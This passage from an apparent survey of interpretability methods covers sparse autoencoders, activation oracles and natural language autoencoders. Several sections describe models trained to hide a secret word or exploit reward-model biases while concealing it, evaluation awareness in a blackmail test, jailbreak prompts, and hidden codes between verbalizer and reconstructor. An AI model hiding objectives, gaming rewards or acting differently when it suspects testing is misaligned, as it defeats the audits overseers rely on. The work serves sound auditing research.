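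Later tools have automated much of the routine work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes and displays attribution graphs for open models and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. A person can start from labels written by a language model, though Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable. Grouping related features and interpreting the whole graph take more judgment. In the addition example, the researchers first mislabeled several features from sample texts, even though they could plot each feature's response to every possible sum.

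### Whether the features are the model's own

All of this assumes that activations split into features that people can name, and that the dictionary finds the ones the model uses. If so, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should largely agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features matched across runs. A feature found in only one run might still be real, since a limited dictionary has to leave something out. But a dictionary's full list of features can't be the model's unique set of concepts.

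Another check is to apply the tool to a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. This may happen because text already has sparse structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A dictionary can then have clear features for words and topics without revealing any learned computation.

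This undermines the average interpretability scores that researchers often use to compare dictionaries. It casts less doubt on the rhyme example, because a random network cannot write a couplet, let alone change its ending when someone edits one feature. The average scores don't show which features of trained models come from learned computation, though some clearly do.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied whether features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes to do this and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They had hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in that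 data.

Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about twenty features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new jailbreaks. So did linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had discarded some relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's later, more general shift toward problems with more direct safety benefits.

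Other researchers reached a similar result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, tested whether sparse autoencoders have an advantage in settings that make concepts hard to detect. They did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

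A feature can be a poor detector and still help a person understand a computation, so these results don't refute attribution graphs. But they remove one reason to trust the features, which is that an accurate list of a model's concepts should make those concepts easy to detect.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from full decomposition too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains the change mainly by an urgent need for interpretability, since models have behaved badly in ways that call for investigation and can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The team now favors work that could improve safety within 18 months. Its newer tools include natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe activations in sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations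 of LLM Activations*).

### Self-repair

Interventions are the best evidence that a feature matters, but they can mislead because other parts of the network may compensate for the part a researcher removes. This is known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw it in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the heads that copy a name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they removed an attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss, even though nobody had trained the model to survive damage, for instance by switching off random parts.

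Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models. It was usually partial and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. One cause, separate from any backups, is that a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before computing its output scores. Removing a part can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. This alone could restore up to 30 percent of an attention head's direct contribution.

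If a researcher removes an attention head that adds 3 points to the right answer's score, other heads may add 2 points that they were not adding before, so the score falls by only 1. The test then underestimates the head's contribution by two thirds. If the researcher then studies the damaged model, the heads that compensated will look important, even though they do little in the intact model. Removing parts in pairs or larger groups can reveal these backups, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

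Ameisen and colleagues prevent some of this in their tests by keeping attention patterns fixed and not letting the MLPs in the layers they edit react to the change. Later layers can still compensate. The restrictions make it easier to check a particular arrow in the graph, but the result no longer shows how the whole model would respond without them.

### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

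Cammarata's figure of about 90 percent of neurons with one main function comes from newer models, better tools and a looser idea of which concepts belong together. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and expanded to neighboring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

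Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. That test was rather easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

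Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of them never mentions John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if it is moved to most other layers. Changing a fact in the model usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

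If these findings hold up, researchers could build attribution graphs without training a dictionary. They would avoid reconstruction error from the MLPs, disagreement between two dictionaries for the same model, and the need for a new dictionary each time a company updates its model. This already works on some tasks. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. About a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In work on safety audits, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had trained in and hidden.

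However, Ameisen and colleagues had compared their features with neurons in 2025, and the features did much better on every measure. The two sets of results involve different models and ways of choosing neurons, so the matter isn't settled. A human reader also has to choose between a short list of dictionary features that leaves things out and a complete list of neurons that is far too long to read. The Haiku transcoder uses about 235 features per token, while the largest Gemma 3 model, by inneratom-ai's count, needs hundreds of thousands of neurons, though these numbers describe different models and different standards of accuracy.

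The measured sparsity of neurons depends on which ones researchers count. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few specialized blocks, called experts, and to one shared block that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared block untouched. inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared block is included. Using neurons would also not prevent self-repair or explain which tokens attention heads attend to.

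### Larger models, longer runs and rarer concepts

Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are too small to hold every concept Haiku may know. Adding features reduces the error but also makes each feature more specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features, so a person would have to group more of them by hand. Larger dictionaries were also slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes to the original model. Computing time also rises much faster than model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, while one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours, roughly 18 times as long.

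Attribution graphs are a worse fit for long agentic runs, in which a model works through a task over many steps, because each graph explains only one token. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and a person needs three hours for each graph, explaining all of them would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Someone therefore has to pick the important tokens first, which requires knowing roughly where the problem is. The prompt for each graph also gets longer as the run continues. With 235 active features per token, a history of 100,000 tokens contains more than 23 million active features that could have influenced the next step.

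Rare concepts may be the most serious problem for safety. A dictionary learns a feature only if the feature improves the reconstruction often enough to justify including it. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku transcoder on about 16 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 16 times. They ran into this problem when they gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

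Neurons avoid part of this problem because they exist whether or not anyone has seen them fire, but their descriptions still depend on the text used to test them. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes, and a smaller sample could easily have missed this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) bases its objection to the neuron results on the field's purpose, which is to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody expected. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

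## Models trained to describe another model's activations in words

A person can learn little from a feature or a neuron until someone has labeled it, and a single prediction can involve hundreds of them. Some researchers skip the labeling by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and write about them in ordinary language. Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions to train on. One solution is to train on questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they chose the text that produced the activations. Another is to have a second model rebuild the activation from the description, and to reward descriptions that make this possible.

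### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5. Each question contains placeholder tokens, for example a few question marks followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, just after its second layer, and v is an activation from the model under study, the researchers replace h with

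h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer.

The training set had about a million examples. Some came from conversations in which the other model had been told to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to describe its tone. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. These examples can be made from any text without labeling, because the text itself contains the answer.

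The oracles were then tested on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given a model's activations on prompts that didn't mention the word, an oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including prompting the model to reveal its secret.

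However, an oracle gives an answer even when it has little information. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the answers were often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems with better training questions. To write these questions, a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second half, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first half alone.

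Bauer and colleagues also asked each question ten times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3 percent were right, but this left an answer for only 19.4 percent of the items. Agreement filters out random guesses, but it would not remove an error that the oracle repeats every time. Bauer and colleagues note that people can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

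### A list of concepts between two models

An oracle's answer gives no sign of which part of the activations it depends on. Researchers at Transluce tried to fix this by making all the information pass through a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the oracle into an encoder, which produces the list, and a decoder, which answers questions from the list without seeing the activations. For each token's activations a, the encoder computes

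a′ = V · TopK(W·a + b)

The table of weights W scores 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V turns the result back into activations the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small set of extra trainable weights. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many different questions.

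For most of the training, the researchers cut web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama processed the first two pieces, the encoder received Llama's activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. The loss is the sum of −log p over the third piece's tokens, where p is the probability the decoder gave the correct token. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

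With more training data, the labels that a language model wrote for the concepts in the decoder's encoder became better at predicting when each concept would be active, but this improvement leveled off after about 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts kept improving and overtook the encoder. Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions also leveled off, so the prediction task is probably the cause. The plateau is a problem for this approach because its main attraction is that it should improve with scale.

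Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could report things that Llama did not. In one test, the prompt was a jailbreak requesting harmful instructions as part of a story about a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action half the time, and every other method did so less than 30 percent of the time. In another test, a user asked for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it got the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick, while the decoder was much more likely to mention the shortcut.

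Restricting the decoder to a list of 16 concepts also left out some information. A version that received the full activations did best on the secret shortcut, and it recognized one complicated jailbreak more than three times as often as the restricted version.

In return, people can check an answer against the list of active concepts. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. This is weak support, because the same label covers periods and references to future events. The check worked better on Llama's error of treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9. About 30 percent of the decoder's answers described Llama as thinking of times and dates, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 percent of cases. Researchers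 had already corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

### Steinhardt's case for interpretability assistants

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, presents the decoder as the start of a broader program. He proposes that researchers train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons whose removal turns off a given behavior. Because a computer can check the results, researchers can train the assistant on as much data as their resources allow, and it may become superhuman at understanding that one network. They also have to make its knowledge available to people, either through a bottleneck that people can read or by rewarding the assistant for helping people.

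Gao wants people to understand the network itself. Steinhardt thinks this may be impossible, but also that researchers who look only for practical results neglect how a network builds complex computations from simpler ones. In Steinhardt's plan, the assistant has the full understanding, and people ask it questions whose answers they can often test. Sparse concepts are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not the network is made of them. Huang and colleagues imagine a person as the decoder, in which case training would make the encoder's concepts legible to people by design. A language model is a very rough substitute for that person.

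The argument depends on choosing a task with no shortcuts. An assistant that reliably predicts the effects of new interventions must encode information about the network's internals. Continuing web text, which is what the decoder mostly trained on, is a weaker test, because the decoder could recover Llama's input text and continue it by itself. Making what the assistant has learned available to people is a separate problem from training it, as the results with and without the concept list show.

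### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the list of concepts with ordinary sentences and trained their system without questions. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from that description alone. It has the same layers as the original model up to the point where the activation was taken, followed by a simple learned conversion.

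If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations, all of which the researchers first scale to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (loss) / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the autoencoder gives 0.2, it explains 75 percent of the variance.

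The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the correct activation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because nobody knows the correct description. For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the description with the 0.2 error more likely and the one with the 0.4 error less likely.

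At the start of training, the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each, then trained both parts on these guesses as a warm start. After this, the explained variance was 30 to 40 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 60 to 80 percent, and each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount.

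Training and using these models takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. At 500 tokens per description, describing every activation at one layer of a 100,000-token transcript would take 50 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone still has to choose which parts to examine, as with attribution graphs.

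### Why the descriptions are readable

The loss does not reward readable text. Any string of tokens that lets the reconstructor recover the activation is as good as a clear sentence. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The descriptions stay readable because of the warm start and because of a penalty for moving away from it. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximizes

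−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · D

where D measures how far its word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Even with the penalty, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested how much the autoencoders depend on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers first added a sentence to every guess, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, probably because descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives no information about the activation. The researchers then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. The resulting autoencoder explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent after a normal warm start, although 99.3 percent of its claims were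 implausible.

One reason may be that Claude quoted the last word of each snippet correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of the description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor learned to use. Zhang and Turner used a small, older model and relatively little data, so the figures may not hold for larger models. But the experiment shows an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when almost every claim in its descriptions is false.

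*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. For example, the nickname "Shorty" can identify a tall man to his friends even though it describes him wrongly.

### Checking descriptions against other evidence

Since the reconstruction score can't show that a description is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one by editing it. They returned to the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's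 activation at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Adding a direction that favors the word "mouse" might also make the model say it without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. But the model's original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

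The descriptions also led to a discovery that researchers could check directly in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

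### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training, which suggests that reconstruction depends little on exact wording. Summarizing the descriptions made reconstruction much worse, as expected, because summaries remove information.

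These tests rule out a code that depends on exact phrasing or word order, but a code could also consist of false statements. If "king" always stood for something unrelated to kings, translating it into French would preserve the code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation is known. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording stopped being useful, while true claims remained useful.

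Dingeto found a different problem in an autoencoder that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When he changed specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, only about 2 percent of the changes had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the reconstruction score seems to come from the general subject of the text. If the reconstructor barely uses the details, training on that score does little to correct the verbalizer when it gets them wrong.

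### Confabulation

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model divide descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check them against the text. Zhang and Turner report that, in these results, 64 percent of claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about finer details.

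True claims were more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Removing a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. The study covered only claims about the text. The reason to use the method is to learn what the model is thinking, and nobody can check claims about that in this way.

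Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw the same trend, with plausible claims falling from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, more than 75 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative, because another model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

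The 75 percent figure may overstate the problem because Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. A correct report that the model plans to end the next line with "rabbit" could therefore count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also identify a kind of true statement that the usual training does not reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and it points right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the options. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" shows that the activation points right, so the description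 earns a reward. On the three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information, while false claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, so it can reduce confabulation but not rule it out.

### Suspicions that a model does not voice

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. This makes tests less informative, because a model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Developers usually notice evaluation awareness only when the model mentions it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed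 scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. More than 5 percent of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

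The verbalizer might just recognize a familiar benchmark and add that it is a test, so the researchers tried to change how strongly the model believed it was being tested. They rewrote evaluation prompts to sound more natural, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also steered the model toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. This is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations, though the verbalizer may have been responding to the added direction rather than to a change in what the model believed.

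The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Even tokens right next to a voiced suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention suspicion. The researchers therefore use the numbers only to compare evaluations, not as the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The same researchers tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI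 agent then questioned Haiku and had to find out why it behaved oddly.

With the autoencoder, the agent found the reason 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. It succeeded less than 3 percent of the time without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of Haiku's response, and found references to known biases of reward models.

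This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of its attempts. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents from Haiku's initial training, it found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

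### Whose knowledge the description contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions can draw on its own knowledge. If an activation shows that the text mentions France, the verbalizer can write that the other model is representing Paris, whether or not that is true. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two methods that predate activation oracles, using a common benchmark of questions about facts related to the text, such as a country's currency. Given Llama's activations, the better method answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. A copy of Llama given only the original text and the question also scored 64 percent.

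Li and colleagues then trained the two models on different facts. They first trained only the model under study on biographies of invented people, which included details such as favorite foods and sports. Verbalizers not trained on the biographies got none of these details right. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the verbalizer on such facts. It still gave the "correct" favorite food up to 45 percent of the time, depending on the method. These facts could not have been in the activations, so the correct answers came from the verbalizer's own training.

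Activation oracles have the same weakness. Jakkli and colleagues found that many apparent successes came from what they call text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby text from the activations and uses it to answer. Other successes came from the oracle's general knowledge.

The best reply comes from tests where the answer is in neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test with invented people, each randomly assigned real foods and sports. Given only a person's name, oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, while models without oracle training answered about 5 percent correctly. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Because these oracles had never seen the biographies, they must have read some facts from the activations. Most of their answers were wrong, however.

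Natural language autoencoders can also report things they didn't learn in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 12 models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Verbalizers trained only on the original versions of these models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. Some of these successes could be guesses from the conversation, since the models had also learned to give hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the altered model. Much of what both models represent about the text should cancel out, leaving mainly what the extra training changed. The verbalizer still recovered the secret word for most of the models.

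Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their method leaves less room for guessing than an oracle does, because nobody asks the verbalizer a question. Someone who asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support, reporting that readers of an autoencoder's descriptions were somewhat better at picking out the true account of a model than readers of an oracle's answers about the same activations. But the two kinds of text shared only a minority of their concepts, so at least one of them omits much or includes much that is made up.

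The success of the Haiku audit doesn't show that Haiku was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights already contained the fictional study, and its descriptions may have come partly from that knowledge. This didn't matter for the audit, because the copy had learned the same things as the original and any route to the hidden objective was good enough.

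### What words leave out

All these methods assume that ordinary language can express whatever matters in an activation. An autoencoder that explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance loses the rest, and the score doesn't show whether the lost part affects the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even if other techniques can detect it. They haven't found this to be an obstacle in their audits so far, but an audit that relies on descriptions would miss whatever the descriptions leave out. A description of one activation also can't show what algorithm the model is running, such as how Haiku handles the last digit separately when it adds two numbers.

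Descriptions may omit even information that words could easily express. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, a simple probe could recover certain facts from the activations 55 to 72 percent of the time, but those facts appeared correctly in the verbalizer's descriptions only 15 to 26 percent of the time. Training also rewards the verbalizer for using words as a code when their plain meaning doesn't carry enough information to rebuild the activation. Training for better reconstruction could therefore make the descriptions less trustworthy.

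Dingeto proposes changing the model under study, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights. During training, additional predictors push the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the verbalizers were correct only about 45 percent of the time, but a separate probe could usually distinguish their true claims from their false ones. Developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't help with a danger nobody has thought of or a concept people have no word for.

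## A small transformer explained to a proof checker

A verbal description of a model's activations can be false and still get a good reconstruction score. When an explanation has to support a proof, however, a mistake in it can weaken the proven result but never make it untrue. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a small transformer makes it possible to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

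### The largest of four numbers

The transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLPs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights. On average, the copies were right on 99.92 percent of all possible inputs.

The researchers worked out the mechanism by studying one copy, then confirmed it in the others. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the head therefore gives about 53 percent of its attention to 31 and 47 percent to the three 30s together, so the model should output 31, but by a narrow margin. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01 percent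 of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has the form

accuracy ≥ b

where accuracy is the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right and b is a number computed from the weights. The proof has two parts. One is a program that takes in the weights and outputs b. The other is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

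People found the mechanism and devised 102 ways of using it in a proof, while the program only does arithmetic. Someone who trusts the general argument can accept the result without knowing how the network works. But no software has checked that argument. Jason Gross, who led the project, said in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that it was worked out with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle it. The argument also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results, and the researchers left rounding for later work.

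### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no computation, but that bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees practically nothing. The useful proofs lie between these extremes.

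| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Three numbers at a time are enough to find the worst case | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so two at a time are enough | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | One simple pattern describes nearly all the attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
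| Quadratic attention | The same pattern, with a cheaper limit on what it leaves out | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The cubic proof considers only the largest number, the last number and one other. For the input 5, 20, 31, 12, it checks inputs containing only 31, 12 and either 5 or 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original input. This leaves at most 64³ combinations of numbers, about 262,000, and the proof assumes the worst order for each. The bound is below the true accuracy because, when the network fails on one simplified input, the proof counts every related input as wrong, including any the network gets right.

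The sub-cubic proofs save more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike. They count an input as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. The last two proofs in the table also simplify the attention scores. Those savings barely change the number of operations in a network this small, but they matter more in larger networks.

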